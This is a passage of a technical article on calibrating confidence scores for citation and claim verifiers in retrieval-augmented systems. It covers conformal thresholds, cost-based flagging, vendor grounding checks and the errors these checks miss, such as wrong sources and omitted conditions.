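The direction in which a correction is transferred also matters. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, on two sets of arithmetic problems. It solved 82% of the easier set and 35% of the harder one. An isotonic correction learned on the easier set reduced the calibration error on the harder set by 0.209. A correction learned on the harder set raised the error on the easier set by 0.189, presumably because it lowered the model's confidence too far. A correction learned from Qwen3-4B's answers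 to the easier problems raised Llama's error on the same problems even more, by 0.458.

A correction fitted on one collection can also work on a similar one. Dixit and Pandey fitted theirs on one set of claims about Wikipedia and got a calibration error of only 0.0125 on another. A company that adds contracts to its handbook assistant should still label some contract citations before it shows readers a percentage.

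### When a model states its own confidence

Many systems ask the model for a percentage, which looks like a probability. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, tested such percentages with four small open models answering questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1 from early 2025. Average calibration error ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and search method.

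In one experiment, two of the tested models received a passage with the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages. Adding passages that supported a wrong answer raised the calibration error by about a third, while stated confidence stayed much the same. Adding passages that were irrelevant or only on the same topic made the models state higher confidence than they did with the first passage alone.

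Platt scaling on the stated percentage gives every answer with 90% confidence the same estimate, whether or not the passages conflict. To account for conflicts, a team would have to calibrate answers with conflicting passages separately, or add the conflict as another input, as Dixit and Pandey did with their verifier signals.

Liu and colleagues instead trained the models on about 2,000 examples to judge the passages before answering and stating a confidence. In tests with a real search program, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.472 to 0.193. The other three models improved too, but their errors remained between 0.286 and 0.415. The training also teaches the model to fall back on its own knowledge when passages conflict. That would be a poor rule for questions about a company handbook, which was probably not in the model's training data.

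Newer models do better on questions they can answer from memory. In September 2026, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Claude, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. The models received no documents, so these results don't show how they would handle conflicting passages.

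In the same study, DeepSeek also wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each. Wikipedia supported 83 claims, contradicted five, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 12. Average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and still 0.830 for the contradicted ones.

That high figure doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated. Across the 88 claims that Wikipedia either supported or contradicted, average confidence was about 0.91 and 94% were supported, so the model was slightly underconfident overall. When nearly all claims are accurate, even a well-calibrated system gives high estimates to most of its few errors. In the three-group example, the four bad citations in the top group would all get 0.96. Five contradicted claims are also too few to establish how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, because changing one claim's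 score could move the AUROC by as much as 0.2.

Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the request. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different but equivalent wording, the stated confidence for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a cutoff of 0.8. A correction fitted with one prompt may therefore stop working if a developer rewrites the prompt.

Other results are much worse. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) collected 17,420 self-evaluations from 13 models and found that average confidence was only 0.005 higher for correct decisions than for incorrect ones. In 40% of model-dataset pairs, it was higher for the incorrect ones. A system should treat a stated percentage as a raw score until labeled examples from its own data show that the percentage tracks accuracy.

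### Calibrating each statement in an answer

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) applies these corrections to individual statements. The program splits an answer into short claims and gives each a confidence score by checking the claim, measuring how often it appears in repeated answers, or combining the two. It then applies temperature or Platt scaling to the scores.

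The measured calibration was often worse than with simpler methods. The table gives the calibration error for four models from 2024. TriviaQA contains ordinary factual questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The raw score is the probability the model gave its answer, adjusted for length.

| Model and dataset | Raw score | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling | Claim-level method |
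|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.200 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.123 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.310 | 0.142 | 0.044 | 0.126 |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 0.090 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0.386 | 0.363 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
| Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.241 | 0.176 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.066 | 0.419 |
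| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.366 | 0.118 | 0.412 |

The claim-level method beat the raw score in only two of the eight cases and beat temperature scaling in one. Abbasli and colleagues write that the method improved on the raw scores for every model on TriviaQA, but their figures show no improvement for Llama or Mistral. They attribute the poor result for GPT-4o on TruthfulQA to false claims that the model makes fluently and repeatedly, which get high scores from both signals.

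The claim-level method's best calibration error was 0.006, for GPT-4o, but this shows only that its average estimates matched the observed rates. On the same questions, it was worse than the raw score at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.623 against 0.765) and had a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.163). The method had one clear success, on TruthfulQA, where its calibration error for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.066, compared with 0.325 for the model's stated confidence.

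These results show that splitting an answer into statements doesn't make the scores calibrated, and that a team should compare any elaborate method with temperature scaling before paying for the extra model calls. They don't justify going back to one score per answer, because the simpler methods can't locate an error within an answer.

### Rare errors and wrong labels

Most citations and statements in a good system are accurate, which makes calibration hard to measure in the groups where it matters most. Suppose that, of 1,000 citations, 900 fall in the top group of the earlier example, 70 in the middle and 30 in the bottom, with the same accuracy in each group as before. The calibration error is then only 0.022, because most of the citations in the average come from the top group. The middle group's estimates are still off by 0.15, and flagging decisions are most likely to change in that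 group.

A random sample of 200 citations would contain only about 14 from the middle group. Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled examples improved calibration substantially, but the correction became stable with fewer labels on harder problems, where the model made more confident mistakes to learn from. They suggest including more examples that the model got wrong. For a flagging system, labelling extra items with middling and low scores is safer, because choosing items by score does not distort the accuracy within each score range. Choosing known errors makes every range look less accurate than it is unless the team corrects for the selection.

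Small samples also tend to exaggerate the calibration error, because chance differences in either direction add to it. If a perfectly calibrated verifier gives ten citations a score of 0.9, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.9 by about 0.07 on average. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured one model's error on repeated samples from the same dataset. The error averaged 0.263 in samples of 50 items and 0.240 in samples of 500, and individual results varied about five times as much in the smaller samples.

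Groups of 100 also leave a lot of uncertainty. If 45 out of 100 citations are accurate, the true rate probably lies between 36% and 55%. The handbook's paid-leave citation could therefore be slightly more likely to be accurate than not, and showing readers "45%" would suggest more precision than the data support.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, they change the accuracy side of the calibration error but leave the scores alone. If people mislabel 10% of the items in each of the three groups, the expected results are:

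| Average score | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 96% | 86.8% |
| 0.60 | 45% | 46.0% |
| 0.15 | 6% | 14.8% |

The measured calibration error falls from 0.083 to 0.075, so the verifier seems slightly better calibrated than it is. A correction based on these labels would also lower the good revision-date citation's score from 0.96 to 0.87 and raise the bad one's from 0.06 to 0.15.

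*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports the same kind of masking in an experiment. Models trained and calibrated on clean labels were overconfident by 6.6 percentage points. With 10% of the labels wrong, the models were underconfident by 4.6 points, yet the calibration error fell only from 7.0% to 6.4%. The wrong labels affected both training and calibration, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

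Many apparent errors are labelling mistakes. Meyer and colleagues first had Claude label the biography claims, and it marked 20 as contradicted. People then checked those 20 and found that 15 of the labels were wrong. In Polat and colleagues' work on band gaps, a property of materials, the verifier flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 were correct experimental measurements that differed from the computed values in the reference database.

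In both cases, people found the mistakes by rechecking items marked as wrong. Rechecking only those items removes false alarms from the labels but leaves any errors that the first check missed, as happened in Fadeeva and colleagues' data. A team that wants to publish probabilities should therefore also have a second person recheck a random sample of the items marked accurate.

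## Where should the threshold be set, and what can it guarantee?

The system flags every citation or statement whose accuracy estimate falls below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more errors but also gives readers more correct items to check. The best setting depends on how much effort a check takes, how much harm a missed error does, and how common errors are. A team can also choose a target, such as catching 90% of bad citations, and use labelled examples to find the threshold that meets it.

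### Setting the threshold by cost

Let *p* be the accuracy estimate for an item, *r* the cost of reviewing it, and *m* the cost of missing an error. If the system flags the item, the reader spends *r* on checking it, whether or not anything is wrong. If the system doesn't flag it, the chance of an error is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *m*. Flagging is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × *m* > *r*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *r* / *m*

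If a review costs 1 and a missed error costs 10, the threshold is 0.9. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Applied to the handbook citations, with the group accuracies from the previous section as estimates, the rule gives these results:

| Statement | Source | Support score | Accuracy estimate | Expected cost without a flag | Flag at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks of paid leave | Source 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 5.5 | Yes |
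| Applies from the first day | Source 2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 9.4 | Yes |
| Revised in 2025 | Source 1 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.4 | No |
| Revised in 2025 | Source 3 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 9.4 | Yes |

The citation for 16 weeks of paid leave shows why the rule needs calibrated estimates. Its raw score of 0.62 would pass a threshold of 0.6, but its calibrated estimate of 0.45 would not. If a product accepts only raw-score thresholds, the team can convert the calibrated threshold to a raw score. On the Platt curve from the previous section, a calibrated threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.91.

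Estimates far from the threshold don't have to be precise. The middle group's likely range of 36% to 55% is entirely below 0.9, so the system should flag its citations. The top group is closer to the threshold. With 96 of 100 citations accurate, its true rate probably lies between 90% and 98%, just high enough for a threshold of 0.9. If missing an error were as bad as doing 100 reviews, the threshold would be 0.99 and the system would flag all four citations, so the flags would be useless and somebody should check everything.

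Citations and statements need separate thresholds because a wrong statement can do more harm than a wrong citation. An employee loses a minute by opening source 3 and finding no revision date, but loses four weeks' pay by planning around 16 paid weeks.

The rule also assumes that a review always finds the error. If reviewers find only half of the errors in what they check, a flag saves half as much, so the threshold falls to 1 − *r* / (0.5 × *m*), or 0.8 in this example, and the rule produces fewer flags.

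### How the share of bad citations changes the choice

The best verifier setting also depends on how many citations are unsupported. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 are. The table applies the recall and specificity that Goo and colleagues measured on SciFact for a lenient verifier, AttrScore-3B, and a strict one, GPT-4o. The last column again uses a penalty of 1 for a review and 10 for a missed error.

| Policy | Bad citations caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Total cost |
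|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 500 |
| Lenient verifier | 27 | 95 | 22% | 352 |
| Strict verifier | 46 | 513 | 8% | 599 |
| Flag everything | 50 | 950 | 5% | 1,000 |

The strict verifier misses only four bad citations, but at this weighting of missed errors against reviews, it is worse than having no flags. It is the best choice when one missed error is as bad as 23 to 110 reviews. Above 110, it is better to check every citation, and below about 4.5, it is better to flag nothing.

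If 200 of the 1,000 citations were unsupported, the lenient verifier would catch 108 of them and raise 80 false flags, while the strict one would catch 184 and raise 432 false flags. The strict verifier would now have the lower total cost, 776 against 1,108 for the lenient one, even though the cost of each error has not changed.

These false flag counts are probably too high for real answers. In the earlier sample from AI research assistants, GPT-4o flagged 67 citations per 1,000, compared with 559 in the table. A team should repeat the calculation with rates from its own system.

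The accuracy estimates also depend on the share of bad citations. In the invented calibration sample, 147 of 300 citations were accurate, and the middle group contained 45 of those 147 and 55 of the 153 inaccurate ones. If 95% of citations are accurate in the live system, and the verifier scores good and bad citations as it did before, the middle group would contain about 291 accurate citations and 18 inaccurate ones out of every 1,000 live citations. The estimate for a score of 0.62 would rise from 0.45 to 0.94, and the system would stop flagging the paid-leave citation. A calibration sample in which half the citations are bad, as in many benchmarks, will therefore cause far too many flags in a system where errors are rare.

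### Thresholds in commercial products

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a check that gives each response a grounding score and a relevance score. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the developer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score. A setting of 1 is invalid because it would block everything. In the main example, both thresholds are 0.7, and the service blocks any response that scores below 0.7 on either measure. AWS also recommends 0.7 as a starting point for conversational and reasoning uses on its Standard tier. According to a post on the AWS News Blog, a customer-facing financial application may need a high threshold.

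Blocking needs a different rule from flagging because an unnecessary block deprives the reader of a good answer, while an unnecessary flag makes them check one. If *b* is the harm of losing a good answer, blocking does less harm on average when (1 − *p*) × *m* > *p* × *b*, or *p* < *m* / (*m* + *b*). If the grounding score were a calibrated probability, 0.7 would be the right threshold when letting a bad answer through does about 2.3 times as much harm as blocking a good one. AWS doesn't describe the score as a probability, and its documentation gives no catch rate for any threshold.

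AWS warns that the service's two tiers can also score the same response differently, so the same threshold can have different effects on each. The Classic tier lowers the score for any information that the source doesn't state, even a reasonable inference, while the Standard tier is designed to handle reasoning and conversational phrasing. AWS tells developers to retest their thresholds before switching tiers.

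A bigger limitation for flagging is that the service combines all the sources and scores the response as a whole. A developer could instead submit each statement separately with its cited passage and use the setting that returns scores without blocking anything.

Microsoft's tools offer less control over the threshold. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* describes a groundedness test that has a language model rate a response from 1 to 5, with 3 as the default pass mark. A stricter version, Groundedness Pro, returns only true or false. *Groundedness detection* covers a related service for live applications, which also returns a yes-or-no result. Developers can change its sensitivity by choosing a medical or general setting, but the documentation describes no adjustable threshold.

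Microsoft's live service can also rewrite a response to match its source. In one example, it changes an interest rate of 5% to the 4.5% in the supplied document. Such rewriting is risky if the document is out of date. In the earlier case, the company had abolished the six-month rule without editing the handbook, so the correction would replace a true statement about first-day leave with a false one. Microsoft advises developers to keep their sources accurate and current.

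OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* also gives a "confidence threshold" of 0.7 in a sample configuration for a check that uses GPT-5. The match with Amazon's number means little because the scores come from different models.

### Guaranteeing a catch rate

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from labelled errors so that the catch rate has a known lower bound. Goo and colleagues apply it to citations as follows:

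1. People label a set of citations, and the team keeps the *n* unsupported ones.
2. The verifier scores these *n* citations, and a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For a target catch rate of 1 − α, the program calculates *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α) and rounds it up to a whole number.
4. The *k*th lowest score becomes the threshold τ, and the system flags every citation that scores τ or less.

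With 25 unsupported examples and a target of 90%, *k* is 26 × 0.9 = 23.4, rounded up to 24, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 25 scores.

The proof needs one assumption, called exchangeability. It means that the next unsupported citation comes from the same kind of material as the labelled ones, so that every ordering of the 26 scores is equally likely. The new citation is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 26. The system flags it if its rank is 24 or lower, which has a probability of 24/26, or 92%. In general,

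P(*s*_new ≤ τ) ≥ *k* / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α

If several citations have exactly the threshold score, the system flags all of them, so ties can only raise the catch rate.

The proof does not depend on the verifier's quality. A verifier that assigned random scores would also catch 90% of bad citations, but it would flag about 90% of the good ones too. The guarantee does not limit false flags, so a team still needs a verifier that separates good citations from bad ones.

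The rounding in step 3 matters when there are few examples. In 1,000 random splits with 25 examples each, Goo and colleagues found that the ordinary 90th percentile of the scores caught only 84.8% of bad citations, while the conformal threshold caught 92.2%. With 200 examples, the figures were 89.6% and 90.1%. With fewer than nine examples, *k* is larger than *n*, and the only way to guarantee 90% is to flag everything.

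The main test used QASA, the set of 1,375 questions from the earlier test of moving citations. Goo and colleagues created unsupported examples by pairing answers with other passages from the same paper. On examples held back from calibration, the catch rates matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98%. The 90% threshold also required little reviewing. When four open models wrote citations using prompts from two research assistants, it flagged 3.3% of the citations written with OpenScholar's prompts and 6.1% of those written with PaperQA2's.

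The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. A team has only one set, so its actual catch rate depends partly on which examples it happened to collect. The proof implies that the actual rate will usually lie between 80% and 99% with 25 examples, and between 86% and 94% with 200. A team with 200 examples that aims for 93% has about a 94% chance of catching at least 90%.

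Bad examples take a lot of work to collect. If 5% of citations are unsupported, people have to check about 4,000 random citations to find 200 bad ones.

### When the calibration errors are too easy

The guarantee can fail badly if errors in live use are harder to detect than the labelled errors used to set the threshold. A claim paired with a random passage from the right paper is usually an obvious mismatch, and *AttrScore-3B* gave such pairs an average score of 0.20. Goo and colleagues then applied thresholds set on these pairs to 71 SciFact claims that are contradicted by the research they cite. The cited passages cover the right topic, and these pairs had an average score of 0.50.

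| Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught in QASA | Caught among the 71 contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% |

The 37% comes from only 71 examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 48%, still far below 90%. The contradictions come from a benchmark, and Goo and colleagues regard them as close to the hardest case. They expect errors in real answers to fall between the two sets in difficulty. The handbook's paid-leave citation is a hard error of the same sort, and its illustrative score of 0.62 would pass a threshold of either 0.42 or 0.47.

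A threshold of 0.83 would catch 90% of the contradictions, but it would flag about 46% of the citations in real answers. Out of 1,000 citations with 50 bad ones, the system would flag 460, of which at least 410 would be fine. At the earlier costs of 1 per review and 10 per missed error, the 460 reviews and five missed errors would cost 510, slightly more than the 500 for having no flags. If the live errors were all this hard to catch, the threshold of 0.42 would fall far short of its target but cost less, roughly 380 even with PaperQA2's higher flag rate. Guaranteeing a 90% catch rate is worthwhile here only if a missed error costs more than about ten reviews. Otherwise, the team needs a better verifier or a lower target.

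Goo and colleagues recommend recalibrating on errors from the system that will use the threshold. However, they tell the team to label at least 200 *flagged* citations, all of which score at or below the old threshold. The sample would therefore exclude the bad citations that the system had missed, and the new threshold could never be higher than the old one. The team should sample from all citations, flagged or not.

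The guarantee covers whether the documents support a statement, not whether the statement is true. Goo and colleagues found that the verifier's output had almost no relation to the right answer (a kappa of 0.02) on 843 yes-or-no questions about medical studies.

### Deleting weak statements

Goo and colleagues' program keeps doubtful sentences and marks their citations as unverified. For example, one answer included the claim that a type of fine-tuning may need further training for the best performance. The program flagged it for a person to review because the cited passage only compared fine-tuning with retrieval and no other passage supported the claim.

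*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal filtering, which deletes such statements. The method uses a set of *n* past answers in which every statement has a score and a label. For each answer, a program finds the lowest threshold that would leave only true statements. Suppose an answer has true statements with scores of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.40 and a false one with a score of 0.80. The program has to delete everything that scores 0.80 or less, which removes two true statements along with the false one. It then sorts the *n* thresholds and takes the one at position *k*, where *k* is calculated as before.

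Filtering guarantees that, on average, at least 1 − α of new answers will contain no false statements. This guarantee covers whole answers, whereas Goo and colleagues' covers individual citations. But an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false statements. Suppose a filter empties 60 out of 100 answers and leaves 40, of which 34 are entirely true. The success rate under this guarantee is 94%, but only 85% of the answers that readers see contain no false statements.

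*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, a March 2026 study, reports how many answers still have content after filtering and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question. The study covers biographies, mathematics problems and questions from search engine users. Every scoring method it compared on biographies kept few true statements when the factuality target was high.

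The researchers also tested what happens when new errors resemble true statements. They had GPT-5 nano rewrite 10%, 25% or 50% of the true statements in the test answers into plausible false ones, and left the calibration answers unchanged. The share of error-free answers fell sharply and missed the target. Adding false statements to the calibration answers helped only if there were enough of them. When 25% of the test statements were false rewrites, adding 10% false statements to the calibration answers still left the share far below the target. Adding 25% brought it close, but many more answers ended up empty.

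Changing the model that writes the answers can also break the guarantee. The researchers set thresholds using either 50 human-labelled examples from GPT-4 or answers to 50 questions from the open model they were testing. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. With some entailment models, the share seemed to stay on target when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but it fell short when Llama-3.2-3B did. A company that upgrades its assistant to a new model should therefore label new examples before it relies on an old threshold.

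The filter does not need a large verifier. On biographies, a 184-million-parameter entailment model matched or beat prompted language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used about 29 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b by the paper's estimates, although the abstract gives a figure of over 100. In mathematics, however, prompted models kept more true statements. Numerical scores from prompted models worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, which have only two values and so give the filter very few thresholds to choose from. Averaging five scores helped further.

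### Filtering passages before the answer

A system can also apply a conformal threshold to the retrieved passages, before the model writes anything. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set thresholds to keep a chosen share of the relevant passages. Both its scoring methods met the targets on two document collections. A fixed similarity threshold of 0.50 kept 76% of relevant passages on average, but the share varied by about 20 percentage points between questions.

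At a 95% target, filtering by similarity removed 22% of the text and raised a measure of answer quality from 0.69 to 0.72. Llama 3.3-70B labelled which passages were relevant, so the guarantee is relative to that model's labels. People rechecked a tenth of them. The guarantee also covers only what goes into the prompt, so a model that receives the right handbook page can still drop the qualifier about paid weeks.

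### Finding evidence for and against a statement

Some statements are supported by some retrieved passages and contradicted by others. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) uses an entailment model to score every retrieved passage for support and for contradiction. Separate conformal thresholds then select a support set and a contradiction set for each statement. If at least one retrieved passage supports the statement, the support set will contain a supporting passage at least 1 − α of the time. The same guarantee holds for contradiction.

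One test claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by 10 February 2020. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. The method puts the first version in the supporting set and the second in the contradicting set, so a reader can see the conflict. A check for support alone would pass the claim without showing the second version.

If only one set contains passages, the system labels the statement as supported or refuted to match that set. If both contain passages, it compares the strongest passage in each, and if both are empty, it abstains. The guarantee covers the contents of the sets but not the system's final decision.

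With a 90% target, the method met its guarantee on VitaminC, a benchmark built from such Wikipedia revisions. The support set contained a supporting passage for 92.1% of the claims that had one, and the corresponding figure for refutation sets was 92.9%. The sets are meant for people to inspect, but they include many irrelevant passages. The average support set had 3.3 passages, fewer than half of which supported the claim.

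On FEVER, another set of claims about Wikipedia, the results were only 83.3% and 81.5%, even though Jenkins and Cardei had calibrated the thresholds on other FEVER claims. They had taken the claims in file order. When they shuffled them first, the support figure rose to 88.6%, which suggests that different parts of the file covered different kinds of pages. A team that calibrates on last month's questions and applies the threshold to this month's could have the same problem.

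The thresholds also differed greatly between the two benchmarks, even with the same entailment model and the same target. A passage needed a support score of 0.08 to enter the support set on VitaminC, but about 0.60 on FEVER.

Jenkins and Cardei then tried the VitaminC thresholds in a small live system. A search program fetched eight passages for each of 60 questions, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers and split them into 194 statements, and Claude Fable 5 judged which passages supported or contradicted each statement. The search had found no supporting passage for 176 of them. Most of the 194 statements were remarks about missing information, which a flagging system should remove before checking.

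The support set included a supporting passage for 17 of the 18 statements with real support, close to what the guarantee would suggest. But the system also labelled 54.5% of the 176 unsupported statements as supported, and it abstained on none of the 142 statements that had no evidence on either side. The very low VitaminC threshold probably explains much of this, since one of eight unrelated passages can easily score 0.08. A flagging system that passed every statement with a non-empty support set would have missed many unsupported ones. The sets are better suited to choosing which passages to show a reviewer.

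### What a guaranteed rate means for one answer

Each guarantee limits one kind of error and leaves another unlimited, so an extreme setting can satisfy it without helping the reader.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | An extreme setting that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal flagging | Share of unsupported citations flagged | Flag every citation |
| Conformal filtering | Share of answers with no false statement left | Delete every statement |
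| Passage filtering | Share of relevant passages kept | Keep every passage |
| Two-sided evidence sets | Chance of including a relevant passage, if the search found one | Put every passage in both sets |

To judge how safe a particular answer is, a reader needs to know how often the system's citations fail as well as the catch rate. If 5% of citations are unsupported and the system flags 90% of those, each citation has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported and unflagged. In a report with 20 citations, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%, if the errors are independent. With the same catch rate, if 40% of citations are unsupported, as in some of the web research audits, the chance for each citation is 4% and the chance for the report is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

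The average can also hide poor results on one kind of error. Suppose dropped qualifiers, like the one in the paid-leave statement, make up 14% of a system's errors. The system could catch only 40% of them and still catch about 90% of errors overall, if it caught 98% of the rest. A team can't set a separate threshold for dropped qualifiers, because it doesn't know which citations have them until somebody checks. It can set separate thresholds for groups that it can identify in advance, such as contracts and handbook pages. Jenkins and Cardei tried this on FEVER by grouping claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page's title, and support coverage at the 90% target rose from 83.3% to 86.9%. Each group needs its own labelled examples, so the number of groups depends on how many examples the team can check.

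## What do the checks miss?

Even a verifier that correctly judges whether a passage supports a statement can pass a false statement if the passage is wrong, or flag a true one if the search missed the right page.

### Sources that are wrong

In the earlier case of the abolished six-month rule, a statement of the old rule would still get a support score near 1. A better verifier would score it even higher, because the statement accurately repeats an error in the page.

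Some pages on the open web seem to exist mainly for AI systems to find. Trellner Research's *Three sites made 215,128 "best software" pages for AI. Perplexity cites them* (2026) tested two Perplexity models, Sonar and Sonar Pro. On 2 September 2026, the group asked each model for the five best products in each of 380 software categories and collected the 7,534 citations they returned. Three sites, worldmetrics.org, wifitalents.com and gitnux.org, supplied 181 of the citations, or 2.4%, across 41 categories. The sites list 215,128 machine-generated buying guides in total, far more than there are kinds of software. Two of their home pages are titled "Facts & Grounding Page". Engineers use "grounding" to mean fetching documents for a model to answer from, and few software buyers would use the term.

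The three sites appear to have the same owner, since they share a page template, a domain registrar and a pair of name servers. For "project estimation software", worldmetrics.org and wifitalents.com both rank Float first and Scoro second. If an answer called Float the top-ranked product and cited both pages, both citations would be accurate, but a check that counts agreeing sources could count two sources for a ranking that probably has one origin.

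These counts don't show that the recommendations are bad, and they cover only Perplexity. A bigger source was the blog of Guideflow, a company that sells interactive product demos and competes in none of the 380 categories. It was the third most-cited site, with 194 citations in a quarter of the categories. Trellner Research finds nothing deceptive in the blog, but a reader choosing "RFID software" may want to know that the evidence is an unrelated vendor's marketing.

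AI search tools can also pick up a planted false page quickly. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that these tools cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' attempts with most other topics failed. An invented term may be the easiest case, because there are no accurate pages to compete with the false ones.

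Whether a machine wrote a page is a weak guide to its quality, because many machine-written pages may be accurate and people write false pages too. Constantin (2026), in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship*, reports that over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch showed such signs. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that 18% of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-written.

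Rating the quality of sources helps more than improving the verifier, but crude ratings make mistakes. A rule that flags every citation to a site outside the 100,000 most visited would flag 59.8% of all citations in Trellner Research's sample and still pass gitnux.org, which ranks 42,759th. A rule based on age would catch all three sites, since none existed before December 2023, but it would also penalise every legitimate new site. In a closed collection, the team can give each page an owner and a review date, and the system can mark answers that rely on a page overdue for review. A recently reviewed page can still be wrong, so important facts need a second source with its own evidence or a check by someone who knows the subject.

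A verifier can also miss errors if it checks citations against summaries instead of the original text. To save computation, some systems summarise the retrieved passages and give the writing model only the summaries. Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested one such summariser on the ASQA dataset. Citation precision was 0.86 against the summaries but 0.12 against the original text. Methods that copied sentences verbatim scored 0.43 to 0.49 against the originals. The true gap may be smaller, because one entailment model both traced the summaries back to their sources and scored the citations, and no person checked its results. Even so, a flagging system should run its verifier on the original pages, since readers will open those.

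### Documents that the search did not find

Suppose the handbook has a fourth page, which excludes staff on fixed-term contracts from paid leave. If the search returns only sources 1 to 3, the statement "All employees with six months' service get 12 weeks of paid leave" may well pass, because no verifier can find an exception on a page it isn't given.

The system also flags true statements when the search misses the pages that support them. If the search finds evidence for 85% of true statements and the verifier accepts 95% of those, the system wrongly flags about 19% of true statements (1 − 0.85 × 0.95). A perfect verifier would lower that only to 15%.

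Retrieved passages often lack variety. Khan and Bhuyan retrieved five passages for each of 499 questions that people had typed into Google. For 186 of the questions, all five came from a single document, so no second document could contradict it. In each of four sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, replied "I don't know" to between 17% and 37% of the questions. Some of those refusals were probably mistakes, but others must have occurred because the passages lacked the answer.

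The choice of evidence can affect scores more than the effect a team is trying to measure. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of training models to be more accurate. Changing the source of evidence changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

A second search is more useful here than a second verifier. After the first search, which looks for passages that match the question, the system can search again with the statement as the query, and a third time with words that would appear in an exception, such as "not eligible" or "fixed-term". Source-quality ratings don't help when the relevant page was never retrieved. A reviewer who sees only the retrieved pages would also miss the error, unless they already knew the fixed-term rule, as an HR officer might.

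A low score can mean either that the statement is false or that its evidence is elsewhere. The flag should read "not found in the documents searched" unless a passage contradicts the statement.

### Accurate statements that mislead together

An employee who started last month asks about parental leave, and the assistant answers, "You get 16 weeks of parental leave. Twelve of them are paid." Source 1 supports both sentences, so the checks flag neither. But the answer leaves out that source 2 requires six months of service, which the employee hasn't completed.

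Checks on individual statements can't catch this, because an omitted condition is not in the answer to be scored. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out that most automatic tests of long answers concentrate on precision, the share of an answer's statements that have support. Recall, the share of relevant facts that the answer includes, is much harder to measure because nobody can list every relevant fact. Researchers often use a substitute:

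recall at *K* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

Here *S* is the number of supported statements and *K* is a target number. If *K* is 20, an answer with 20 supported but trivial statements gets full marks, even if it omits the one condition that matters.

Off-topic claims can also inflate a score. When Amatya and colleagues removed claims that were irrelevant to the prompt, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. The irrelevant claims had been easier to support than the relevant ones.

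One possible remedy is a program that lists the conditions, exceptions and conflicting findings in the retrieved passages, then checks whether the answer includes each one. In the new employee example, it would find that the answer omits the service requirement and could add a note that source 2 sets a condition. The program also has to identify which conditions matter to the question, or every answer will get a long list of notes. The two-sided evidence sets described earlier help when an answer cites only one side of a dispute, if the search found both sides.

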